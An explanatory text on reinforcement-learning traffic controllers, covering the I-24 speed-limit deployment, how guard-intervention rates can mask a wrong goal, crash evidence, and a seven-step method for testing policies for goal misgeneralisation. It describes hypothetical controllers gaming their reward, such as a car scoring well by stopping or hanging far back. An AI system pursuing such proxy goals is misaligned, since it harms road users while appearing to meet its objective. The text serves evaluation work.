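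## Learned controllers on real roads and networks

Researchers can test two controllers on identical traffic in a simulation, but not on a real road. Field evidence about learned traffic signals has also been scarce. In *The Real Deal*, Chen, Fang and Sadeh (2022) knew of none that had been deployed. The obstacles they listed were unreliable detectors and communications, the need to show that a controller obeys safety rules, and the mix of cars, buses and pedestrians at a junction. More detailed evidence comes from a motorway. On 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning began setting the speed limits on 17 miles of Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, which carries about 160,000 vehicles a day.

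### From seven simulated miles to seventeen real ones

Variable speed limit signs on overhead gantries show lower limits before a queue, so that drivers slow down gradually instead of braking hard when they reach it. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats each gantry as a separate controller, but all the controllers share one policy.

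A controller has five inputs: the speed and occupancy at its own sensor, the same two readings for the next gantry upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next gantry downstream. Occupancy is the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor. The controller then picks a speed limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph.

The researchers trained the policy with a multi-agent version of PPO, in conditions much simpler than those on the real road:

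| | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 7 simulated miles, westbound | 17 miles in each direction |
| Controllers | 8 | 67 |
| Source of congestion | One busy on-ramp | Many junctions, crashes and roadworks |
| Inflow on the main road | 1,850 vehicles per lane per hour for an hour, then half that | Whatever arrives, day and night |
| Drivers who obey the signs | 5% | Varies |

The training distribution was very narrow, with two inflow levels and one bottleneck, but training still covered many combinations of speed and occupancy because the queue grew in the first hour and shrank in the second. Each controller also receives data only from its own surroundings, and the approach to a queue looks much the same on a long road as on a short one. Before deployment, the researchers tested the policy on a simulated 17-mile road with 34 controllers and several bottlenecks. Traffic moved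 better under the policy than under an algorithm that the road had used earlier.

The reward for each controller has three weighted terms:

r = w_a·r_a + w_s·r_s + w_m·r_m

The first reward term, adaptability, penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The second, safety, rewards limits that step down smoothly before a queue. The third, mobility, rewards a high limit when traffic allows it. None of them measures crashes or journey times, which are what the road authority ultimately cares about. The policy could therefore maximise its reward while journeys became longer.

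### Masking and safety guards

After training, Zhang and colleagues added rules that restrict the policy's choices. US standards let the speed limit fall by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic, so the program starts at the gantry furthest downstream and works upstream. At each gantry it *masks*, or removes from the policy's options, any limit more than 10 mph above the one just chosen downstream. If the gantry at the queue shows 30 mph, the one before it can show only 30 or 40 mph.

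Three guards can then change the policy's choice. The first, speed matching, applies when the policy picks 30 mph, or picks 70 mph while occupancy is above a threshold, and replaces that choice with roughly the measured traffic speed, rounded up to a multiple of 10. The second caps the limit at 55 or 65 mph on stretches with a lower maximum. The third stops a single gantry from showing a higher limit than both of its neighbours.

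These rules can limit the effects of a wrong goal and also hide it. For example, a policy that always picks the highest limit available would pick 70 mph even at a gantry where a queue has slowed traffic to 25 mph. Speed matching would change this to 30, and masking would then leave 40 as the highest option at the next gantry upstream, followed by 50, 60 and 70 at the gantries before it. Approaching drivers would see the limit fall in steps of 10, as the designers want, although the policy ignored the queue.

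A longer queue would reveal the fault, because the gantries showing 40, 50 and 60 would then also be above crawling traffic, and speed matching does not check those limits.

### What "98% without intervention" counts

Within about seven weeks of launch, the system had made roughly 10 million decisions affecting 8 million trips. After a year the count was 70 million decisions and 55 million trips, according to CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24*. Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's choice stood, with no guard changing it, up to 98% of the time. The share depends on which gantries and hours one includes:

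| Decisions that no guard changed | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All gantries, all day | 81.3% | 87.3% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, all day | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Gantries with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.1% | 86.6% |

Leaving out the ten gantries with a lower maximum is reasonable, because changing 70 to 55 on an open road reveals little about the policy. Averaging over the whole day matters more, because traffic flows freely for much of the day and 70 is then obviously right. In the eastbound peak, when the choice is harder, the guards changed more than one decision in eight.

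The figures also count masked decisions as the policy's own. In the example of the policy that always picks the highest limit, only the 30 at the queue would count as an intervention, while the 40, 50 and 60 would count as unassisted decisions.

A high share of unchanged decisions shows that the policy seldom broke the guards' rules, but not which goal it learned or whether it responds to traffic. A sign stuck at 50 mph would have an even higher share, because it would never show 30 or 70, exceed a local maximum or show a higher limit than its neighbours. The guards would change its decisions only if operators had set a temporary maximum below 50.

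Guards can also fail to correct a policy that has learned the wrong goal. In the simulator, slow traffic and a crowded road normally go together, so a policy could learn to lower the limit where the road is crowded instead of where traffic is slow. If a few cars were moving at 35 mph on a snowy night, occupancy would be low and the policy would show a limit of 70 mph. Speed matching would not correct this, because it changes a 70 only when occupancy is high. Nobody has reported such a fault on Interstate 24, but a record of interventions could not rule it out.

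Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the real sensor readings differed from simulated ones. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the points in one dataset must move to match another. For example, turning speeds of 60 and 60 mph into 50 and 40 takes an average move of 15 mph. They took 1,000 observations from each of ten simulation runs and from the westbound peak on each of ten days, then compared every pair of datasets. The simulation runs closely resembled one another, the real days varied more, and the simulated and real data differed most.

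The researchers conclude from the low rate of interventions that the policy is robust to this mismatch, but the sign stuck at 50 would also have a low rate. Their simulated data came from the 17-mile test road, not the 7-mile training road, so the distances do not measure how unfamiliar real traffic was to the policy. The comparison also covers only the inputs, so it could reveal covariate shift but not concept shift, such as a difference in how drivers react to a given limit.

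### Two algorithms on the same traffic

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later compared the learned policy more directly with the previous rule-based algorithm. On 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, the rule-based algorithm ran in the background with the same radar readings as the learned policy, but drivers never saw its limits. Along about four miles of the road, 276 cameras recorded speeds in enough detail to reconstruct what individual drivers would have encountered.

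The researchers counted a warning as successful if a gantry showed 30 mph to a driver who then dropped below 30 before the next gantry. The learned policy gave this warning in 88.6% of the cases that called for it, compared with 74.4% for the rules. About 1.6% of its warnings were false, compared with 1.7% for the rules. Both rates matter because a sign stuck at 30 would never miss a slowdown but would give many false warnings.

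The learned policy still missed 11.4% of slowdowns. When the researchers gave it speeds from the cameras instead of the radar, the missed share fell to 6.0%. The policy and the traffic were the same in both cases, so nearly half of the misses must have come from coarse input data rather than a fault in what the policy had learned. The choice of data also affected the evaluation, since the policy's success rate appeared to be 98.0% when measured against the radar readings it used as input.

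Zhang and colleagues also labelled 546 cases of unusual congestion by hand, many of them caused by crashes. The learned system responded on average less than a minute after the congestion began, while the rules took 2.15 minutes. The traffic management centre took more than nine minutes to log such events. In training, congestion always started at the same on-ramp, so these response times are good evidence that the system's skill carried over to queues that start elsewhere. They are weaker evidence about the policy alone, because the study does not separate the policy's contribution from that of speed matching.

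These results are evidence against some simple wrong goals. A policy that kept limits low everywhere would have given more false warnings, and one that had memorised the usual times of congestion would have been slow to react to crashes. The results do not rule out a proxy that differs from the intended goal only in rare conditions, such as the snowy night.

### Crashes and journey times

It is harder to tell whether the policy made the road safer. Variable limits began on 20 June 2023, at first under conventional rules. In the following year, crashes near gantries showing a lowered limit fell 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. To get the 18.4 figure, Zhang and colleagues ran old sensor data through the algorithm to work out where it would have lowered the limit. Crashes near gantries showing the normal maximum rose 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month.

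Together, the two groups had 42.0 crashes a month before and 42.3 after, while traffic grew by 6.6%. The study's abstract nevertheless reports a 26% reduction, apparently by adding the 14% fall to the 12% rise. A fairer calculation would assume that crashes under lowered limits would otherwise also have risen by 12%, to about 20.7 a month. The actual figure of 15.8 is about 24% lower. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) attributes a 14% reduction in crashes to the system in its heading, and explains only in the text below that this applies when the limits were active.

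None of these figures isolates the learned policy, which was in charge for only the last 15 weeks of that year. The Tennessee Department of Transportation (2025), in its *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)*, does give results by phase. It compared each phase with the same months in earlier years:

| Phase | Control of the signs | All primary crashes | Rear-end crashes |
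|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2023 | Before the new decision system | −18% | −17% |
| September 2023–February 2024 | New system, written rules | −1% | 0% |
| March–December 2024 | New system, learned policy | −16% | −23% |

The last two rows don't show that the learned policy prevented many crashes, because the first phase had a similar fall without it. Serious-injury crashes rose from 27 to 30 in the learned phase, and the estimated cost of all crashes rose by 14%. Average journey times also increased, by 3% eastbound and 7% westbound.

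Switching the system off from time to time would have provided a comparison. The Department rejected this because it did not want to deprive drivers of a possible benefit.

Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, used other motorways around Nashville as a comparison group to estimate how many crashes Interstate 24 would have had without the new signs. Rear-end crashes were 14% below the estimate, and the three categories of non-fatal injury crash were 10% to 18% below. This is stronger evidence that the signs help, because the comparison accounts for area-wide trends. It still provides little evidence about the learned policy, since Gu and Han treated the rule-based and learned periods as one.

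However, they found that typical peak delay per mile rose by about 10% eastbound and 41% westbound. Congestion started 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasted 30 to 60 minutes longer. Part of the westbound increase probably reflects growing traffic. Average westbound peak journeys had already lengthened from 26.1 to 29.7 minutes in the year before the signs went live. They reached 32.5 minutes in the next year, then fell to 31.4 in the year from July 2024, the first full year under the learned policy.

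Gu and Han think the longer congestion probably comes from the system's early and cautious use of low limits. This is close to what the safety term rewards, so the extra delay is not evidence of a wrong goal. Morning commuters heading into Nashville also followed the limits less closely than afternoon drivers going the other way, both before and shortly after the learned policy took over. If officials think fewer crashes don't justify the delay, the remedy is to change the reward.

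A randomised trial could have separated the learned policy's effect from that of the rules without switching off the signs. Each day, a computer could have chosen at random which algorithm set the limits, so that weather, traffic growth and roadworks affected both about equally. The road had 510 rear-end crashes in the ten months of the learned phase. At that rate, it would take about two and a half years to record the 1,600 crashes needed for a 10% difference to reach twice its standard error. Warning accuracy could be compared much sooner because drivers meet queues every day.

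### A hundred cars in November 2022

An earlier experiment on the same road put learned policies in cars instead of on signs. It ran from 14 to 18 November 2022, according to I-24 MOTION, the project that operates the cameras. Researchers drove 100 partly automated cars in ordinary traffic to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which dense traffic repeatedly slows and speeds up for no visible reason. A car that keeps a steadier speed can weaken the wave for the cars behind it.

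In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) describe two kinds of learned controller built for the test. One set the car's acceleration directly, and the other worked through the car's adaptive cruise control. The cars did not communicate with one another, but a central server sent them information about traffic further ahead.

Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) describe training a controller of the first kind in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A simulated lead car replayed a real journey recorded on Interstate 24, followed by one car driven by the policy and 24 simulated human drivers. The researchers used only four recorded journeys, all with stop-and-go waves, because free-flowing traffic has no waves for the policy to smooth.

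The reward penalises harsh acceleration and the fuel used by the learned car and those behind it. With these penalties alone, the car could have scored well by stopping, like the car on the motorway ramp, because a stationary car burns little fuel and never accelerates. The researchers therefore added penalties for gaps that are too small or too large. In simulation, with one car in 25 using the policy, fuel economy improved by more than 15% on journeys with many waves. The smoothing was weaker when other cars could change lanes.

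The field test was less favourable to the policy in one respect, because the automated cars were expected to make up only 1% to 3% of traffic. The cars also did not all run the same software. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) describes a hand-designed controller that ran on one of the 100 cars, and presents evidence that this car dissipated a wave by itself. Any improvement in traffic that week therefore could not be credited to the learned policies alone. The test also lasted only five days in one month, so it covered few of the conditions that a policy would meet in a year. However, such a test can record every speed and gap, which reveals far more about what a policy is doing than a monthly count of crashes.

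Like the speed limit signs, the cars had guards. In the version Lichtlé and colleagues describe, the car brakes hard if a cautious estimate of the time to collision falls to six seconds, and accelerates if the gap ahead becomes too long. But these guards were active during training, and the policy lost reward whenever they took over. Frequent interventions on the road would therefore be a warning that the policy was failing at something it had been trained to do. The speed limit policy was trained without its guards, so an intervention there may only mean that the road authority's rules differ from the reward.

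Rare interventions by the guards would not show what goal the car had learned. When the car is following another and both are travelling at 30 metres per second, the guards allow any gap between 30 and 180 metres. A policy that had learned to stay as far back as possible could remain within those limits indefinitely, using little fuel itself while other drivers moved into the space ahead.

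## How to test a policy across configurations

Before a policy controls a real road, engineers can test it in a simulator under traffic conditions they choose. They can use the seven steps below to measure how much avoidable delay the policy causes in new traffic and then look for the reason. The steps draw on separate studies, most of them about games, and nobody appears to have applied the whole sequence to a traffic signal.

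### Step 1: List what can change

The list should include the hourly volume of each movement, the timing of arrivals, the lane layout, driver behaviour, detector faults, the queues at the start and the length of the simulated period. For each, engineers write down the range in training and the plausible range in use. A year of detector counts gives most of the range in use but may lack rare events such as a road closure.

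Testers should also note which parameters varied together in training, such as direction and volume if north–south traffic was always heavier, because pursuing a proxy goal may not have reduced the policy's reward under those conditions.

This step keeps the test from merely repeating the training conditions. Kirk and colleagues criticise environments in which a random seed determines everything, because researchers can't use them to measure how a policy copes with one particular kind of change. In a traffic simulator, a new seed often changes the arrival times of individual vehicles but not the hourly volumes.

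### Step 2: Hold out three kinds of configuration

Kirk and colleagues distinguish tests by where they lie relative to the training data. *Interpolation* uses values inside the training range, and *extrapolation* uses values outside it. *Combinatorial interpolation* uses values that each occurred in training but never together. In their example, training varies either friction or gravity between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. Testing with both at 0.5 is combinatorial interpolation.

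The same scheme works at the constructed junction. Suppose training varied north–south demand from 600 to 900 vehicles an hour while east–west demand stayed at 300, and varied east–west demand from 300 to 500 while north–south demand stayed at 900. The last column of the table below gives the avoidable queue growth under a policy that always splits the green 60–30 in favour of north–south.

| Test | North–south | East–west | Avoidable growth per hour |
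|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the range | 750 | 300 | 0 |
| New combination | 600 | 500 | 0 |
| Below the range on one parameter | 400 | 300 | 0 |
| Above the range on one parameter | 900 | 700 | 160 |
| Outside the range on both | 300 | 900 | 360 |

This policy passes the first three tests although it never responds to demand, so engineers who used only those tests would wrongly conclude that it generalises well. Reporting the results of each kind of test separately prevents this error and helps locate the cause of a failure. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also describes mixed tests, which extrapolate on one parameter while interpolating on another.

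Kirk and colleagues consider interpolation on a numerical parameter the easiest test, followed by new combinations involving categories, then extrapolation on a number. The hardest is extrapolation to an unseen category, such as a new type of junction. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to handle entirely unseen values correctly. A failure far outside the training range may therefore be a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal, so wrong goals are easier to identify where the individual values are familiar.

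If engineers adjust the policy after seeing its test results, the test configurations have in effect become training data, so some configurations should stay unused until the final test.

### Step 3: Estimate the avoidable delay

Each test configuration needs a conventional signal retuned for its traffic and at least one *reference policy* trained for that configuration. Without these baselines, engineers might attribute delay to the tested policy that no controller could avoid, or overrate the policy because it outperformed a badly tuned signal.

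Suppose a learned policy averages 70 seconds of delay in a new configuration. An actuated signal averages 80 seconds with its old settings and 62 after retuning. Three reference policies average 55, 58 and 66 seconds. The learned policy seems to do well compared with the signal's old settings. But the retuned signal shows that at least 8 seconds of its delay were avoidable, and the best reference policy raises this to 15. If engineers had trained only one reference policy, they might have got the one that averages 66 seconds and concluded that only 4 seconds were avoidable.

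All the controllers should run on the same simulated arrivals, so none benefits from an easier hour. It also helps to pick the best reference controller using one set of runs and measure its delay on another, because the best result in a noisy comparison is often partly due to chance.

A reference policy trained on a single configuration has an advantage because it never has to infer the traffic conditions. Some of the regret measured against it may therefore be unavoidable for any single policy with the same detectors. Training another reference policy on all the test configurations together gives a fairer estimate of what one policy can achieve.

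The existing signal belongs in the comparison too, because regret does not show whether drivers would be worse off than before. Marklund and colleagues add that a policy that falls below this baseline may still do only minor harm, as when a robot knocks over a vase. To grade the harm, they use a second reference value, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. For a junction, a rough equivalent might be a signal whose timing is unrelated to traffic.

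### Step 4: Make rival goals disagree

Engineers next list goals that would have scored nearly as well as the intended one in training. Parameters that varied together are a good source of candidates. At the constructed junction, the policy might favour the north–south queue or whichever street is busier. The list should also include fixed behaviours, such as a memorised timing.

For each pair, they build a configuration in which the two goals require different actions. Swapping demand separates the two goals just mentioned, because the east–west street is then the busier one. They could separate "favour the busier street" from reducing delay by leaving the busier street briefly empty while vehicles wait on the other.

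These configurations should be no harder than those in training, with a similar total volume and familiar queue lengths. Otherwise a policy might fail them for lack of skill. Writing the predictions down before running the tests prevents testers from inventing a goal afterwards that fits whatever the policy did.

### Step 5: Search for high regret

Random tests easily miss rare failures. If a policy fails in one configuration in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no failure. If 300 random tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate across the sampled distribution is below about 1%.

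Engineers can instead look for failures the way Abdel Sadek and colleagues looked for training mazes, by repeatedly keeping the configurations with the highest estimated regret and altering them. This works equally well with a policy that no longer learns. Searching for long delays rather than high regret might find only saturated roads.

Training new references for thousands of configurations would take too long, so engineers need a faster way to estimate the best possible result. They can use the best result from several conventional controllers and the references they already have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, whose own estimate misled the search in the keys-and-chests game, suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best possible result.

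The worst of 1,000 noisy results will be partly due to bad luck. Before investigating it, engineers should rerun that configuration with new random arrivals and train proper reference policies for it.

### Step 6: Retrain briefly

To find out whether a failing policy has the necessary skills, engineers briefly train a copy of it on the configuration where it failed, and give a new, untrained network the same amount of training. They need to decide beforehand how much training counts as brief. If the copy soon approaches the reference policy and the new network does not, the original probably had most of the skills already. This tests the capability condition in Shah and colleagues' definition, and it keeps engineers from attributing a failure to a wrong goal when the policy could not have done what they wanted.

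Quick recovery after retraining does not prove that the goal was wrong. A policy with a memorised timing may need only a small adjustment to learn a better one, and a policy that behaves incoherently in longer queues may need only a few examples of them. Both would pass the test without having competently pursued another goal. Shah and colleagues' definition also requires the original behaviour to fit another goal, and the retrained copy provides no evidence of this because its behaviour has changed.

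Slow recovery is not conclusive either. The training settings may have been poor, so it is worth trying several.

### Step 7: Predict fresh decisions

The last step is to compare how well each explanation predicts the original policy's behaviour in situations that weren't used to form the explanations. This guards against choosing an explanation that fits only the failures already observed.

Suppose engineers collect 50 new situations in which reducing delay calls for an east–west green and protecting the north–south queue calls for a north–south green. The policy picks north–south in 45 of them. A memorised timing predicts 40 of its 50 choices correctly. To allow for mistakes, each explanation assigns a probability of 0.9 to the action it predicts and 0.1 to the other. If it is right k times, its average log probability is

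[k × ln 0.9 + (50 − k) × ln 0.1] / 50

| Explanation | Correct predictions | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Protects the north–south queue | 45 | −0.33 |
| Memorised timing | 40 | −0.54 |
| Random choice | – | −0.69 |
| Reduces total delay | 5 | −2.08 |

A score closer to zero is better. These 50 choices are about 59,000 times as probable if the policy is protecting the north–south queue as they are if it is following the memorised timing, although the first hypothesis predicts only five more of them correctly. This ratio is valid only if the situations are independent. Decisions a few seconds apart in one simulated hour are not independent, so engineers should take each situation from a separate run.

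Brown and Young followed the same principle when they used some of their maze agents' choices to predict the rest. They also recorded how often an agent reached neither of the two objects in a maze, which helps distinguish a lack of skill from a preference.

The model includes a useful consistency check. If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. A rate far from 88% would suggest that the agent is confused or that its preferences depend on the situation.

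### Inferring a goal that nobody listed

Researchers can use *inverse reinforcement learning* to search for the reward function that best explains a policy's behaviour, rather than comparing a few named goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes this problem as underspecified, since many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and says it requires a lot of computation. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that classical versions also assume the behaviour is optimal, but a policy that fails in new traffic may not be optimal for any goal.

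MacDermott and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the level of skill vary. For a single decision, their model predicts

P(action) ∝ e^(β × expected value of the action under the candidate goal)

With β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and with a large β it nearly always takes the best action. For each candidate goal, the method uses the β that best predicts the behaviour. When the goal is unknown, it searches over a class of goals represented by a neural network.

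They tried this in a small grid with a cliff, using policies that were optimal for the true reward. As they enlarged the target area, the true reward explained the behaviour less well, because more policies could succeed by chance. The search over possible goals still found a strong fit, because the policies went to the nearest target squares, which matched a goal of reaching only those squares. Light traffic could mislead in the same way. A policy that reduces total delay might appear to be optimising for only one queue because the other never needed attention.

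MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through intermediate variables, some goal about those variables fits the behaviour at least as well as a goal about the outcome. For example, if a signal affects future delay only through its queues, some goal defined on the queues will fit its behaviour at least as well as one defined on delay, so that fit alone is not evidence that the signal has learned a proxy. Their method requires running other policies in the environment, so traffic logs are not enough, and they warn that it may be intractable in large problems. They suggest that changing the conditions may separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

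Any such method needs checking on policies whose goals are known. *IR³* (2026) does this for language models by training them on five known reward models and comparing the inferred reward with the real one. For a junction, engineers could train one controller on a reward that counts only north–south vehicles and another on total delay. If the tests can't distinguish the two controllers, they should not be used on a policy whose goal is unknown. The same controllers can supply the predictions needed in Step 7.

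### The procedure at the constructed junction

The table shows what four policies would do at the constructed junction. East–west traffic gets its guaranteed 30% of the time, and the controller can choose when. "Almost empty" means one north–south vehicle every two minutes. Irregular arrivals come in groups, but hourly volumes are the same as in training.

| Policy | North–south almost empty | Irregular arrivals | Demand swaps |
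|---|---|---|---|
| Reduces total delay | Mostly green for east–west, with short greens for single north–south vehicles | Fits greens to groups on both streets | Gives east–west at least half the time |
| Protects the north–south queue | Holds north–south green for as long as the rules allow | Fits greens to north–south groups and gives east–west its minimum in the gaps | Keeps east–west at 30% |
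| Repeats a timing | 60–30 | Same green lengths whatever arrives | 60–30 |
| Confused | Choices may change sharply with small changes in the counts | May cope until a queue becomes unfamiliar, then switches erratically | Erratic switching, with no stable split |

Testing a policy with swapped demand can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. A reference policy would show that the queue growth under a 60–30 split is avoidable, but a policy could produce that split either by protecting the north–south queue or by repeating a timing. Brief retraining might correct either behaviour, so its success would not show which one the policy had learned.

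Engineers can tell whether a policy protects the north–south queue or has memorised a timing by testing it with irregular arrivals and checking when each green occurs, not just the hourly totals. A policy that protects the queue would place east–west greens in the gaps between groups of north–south vehicles, while a memorised timing would interrupt those groups as often as expected by chance.

A search for high regret would lead to a different configuration. With no north–south traffic and 1,620 east–west vehicles an hour, a policy could serve every vehicle by giving east–west the full 90% of green time. A 60–30 split that gives east–west only 30% leaves 1,080 of them unserved each hour, the largest avoidable queue growth possible at this junction under that split. But this configuration is a poor test of the policy's goal, because any timing keeps the north–south queue short when that road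 is empty. Adding one north–south vehicle every two minutes makes the prediction clear again. The configuration where a policy does the most harm may therefore need some adjustment before testers can use it to find the cause.

### Detecting unfamiliar traffic and asking for help

Testing cannot cover every configuration, so a deployed policy could also hand over control when conditions look unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues tried this in CoinRun with an agent that ignored displaced coins. They used five measures of the agent's uncertainty about its next action and an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD, which flags inputs far from the training data. They tested each method on 1,000 levels, varying how often the agent handed control to an expert policy.

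The agent always scored higher when it could ask for help than when it acted alone. Asking at random times worked much better than asking when the agent was uncertain, and about as well as using the anomaly detector. Random requests probably helped more than uncertainty-based ones because they often came before the agent had missed the coin. A policy that confidently pursues a wrong goal may show no uncertainty until it is too late to correct the mistake.

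The larger follow-up study, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), had a similar result. It compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Asking the expert for help at random was again among the strongest methods. Simple confidence scores clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments. A policy trained with access to the expert and the test conditions did substantially better than the practical methods in 10 environments, so the practical methods have room to improve.

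They also set the alarm threshold without test data by training a deliberately weakened agent, running it on the ordinary training tasks, and using the original agent as its expert. Methods tuned this way produced the best result in 14 of the 19 environments. Engineers could do the same with an undertrained signal controller.

False alarms are a serious problem. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, under nine kinds of fault or change. The table gives the share of normal moments that set off an alarm when the threshold was set to catch 95% of abnormal ones. Each row gives the result for the detector with the fewest false alarms.

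| Change | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Noisy readings | 0% |
| Abrupt change of regime | 0.6% |
| Rescaled motion | 17% |
| Gradual drift | 49% |
| Stuck engine control | 51% |
| Main engine has a different effect | 76% |
| Delayed readings | 85% |

The best single detector had a false-alarm rate of 38%, averaged over all nine changes. If a junction had this rate and conditions were abnormal 1% of the time, only about one alarm in 40 would be genuine. Mild changes were the hardest to detect. For rescaled motion, the false-alarm rate rose from 17% at the strongest setting to 70% at the weakest.

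The detector with the best overall ranking was slow. It compares each new state with the predictions of learned models. With its conservative default threshold, it took an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm, out of a possible 334. A detector based on rolling statistics, such as averages and trends, took 49.

Engineers testing a traffic detector should compare a suspicious Tuesday evening with ordinary Tuesday evenings, because the detector could have learned to recognise rush hour instead of abnormal behaviour. Mittag and colleagues found a similar problem in a detector tested on landings. When they compared abnormal moments with normal moments at the same point in the landing, its chance of ranking the abnormal moment higher fell from 90% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The detector had mostly been detecting how much time had passed.

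More elaborate detectors are not always better. In *DEEDEE*, Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) used just two statistics: an average over the episode and a measure of similarity to the training data. They matched or beat methods that used about 600 times as much computation. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a more complex signal, which compares the likelihood of each transition forwards and in reverse, and found no added benefit. The paper also warns that frequent false alarms can train operators to ignore alerts, and that developers may overfit their detectors to a public set of faults.

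Robots that request human help have the same problem. In *INSIGHT* (2025), thresholds on a model's uncertainty caught about 80% of the moments when a robot needed help, but only about a third of the robot's requests were necessary. A network trained with strong supervision on when help was needed caught 78% of those moments, and 80% of its requests were necessary. This result was in familiar conditions, and the method requires examples of the failures in advance.

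How a system responds after an alarm also matters. The system in *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (2026) has specialised controllers for two known changes to a simulated body and returns to its original policy when it recognises neither. It returned to the original policy 99% of the time when friction changed, but only 46% of the time when the motors became weaker. With weaker motors, the average score was about 62 with or without the specialised controllers. The fallback did no harm, but the original policy was no better at coping with weak motors.

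For a traffic signal, actuated control is a better fallback than a human expert and costs much less. After a false alarm, the signal loses only the learned policy's advantage over actuated control for a few minutes. However, an alarm detects unusual inputs, not wrong goals. On the concert evening described earlier, the queue counts looked normal, but the traffic that followed did not.

### Limits

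The tests can rank only the explanations that somebody has thought of. As a partial check, engineers can train a flexible model to predict the policy's choices from its inputs. If that model predicts choices in new cases much better than every listed goal and habit does, the list is missing something, though this check won't show what.

A search for high regret can also exploit errors in the simulator. It might find a pattern in which simulated vehicles block each other in ways real drivers would not. Replaying recorded detector data through the policy, without letting it control the lights, shows which actions it would choose for real inputs, but not how real traffic would respond to them.

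Reference policies take a lot of computation to train. Kwesiga and colleagues trained their controllers on 5,000 simulated hours. Training five references for that long in each of 20 configurations would take 500,000 hours, 100 times as much as the original policy. Engineers can avoid most of this training by first comparing the policy with conventional controllers, then training references only where the policy does badly or the result is unclear. However, a configuration where the policy and the conventional controllers all perform poorly will look harmless.

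The results apply only to the policy tested, because training with another random seed may produce a policy with a different goal. Kirk and colleagues note that a policy that keeps learning after deployment would need new checks after every update, which is one reason to prefer a fixed policy when the checks take a lot of work.
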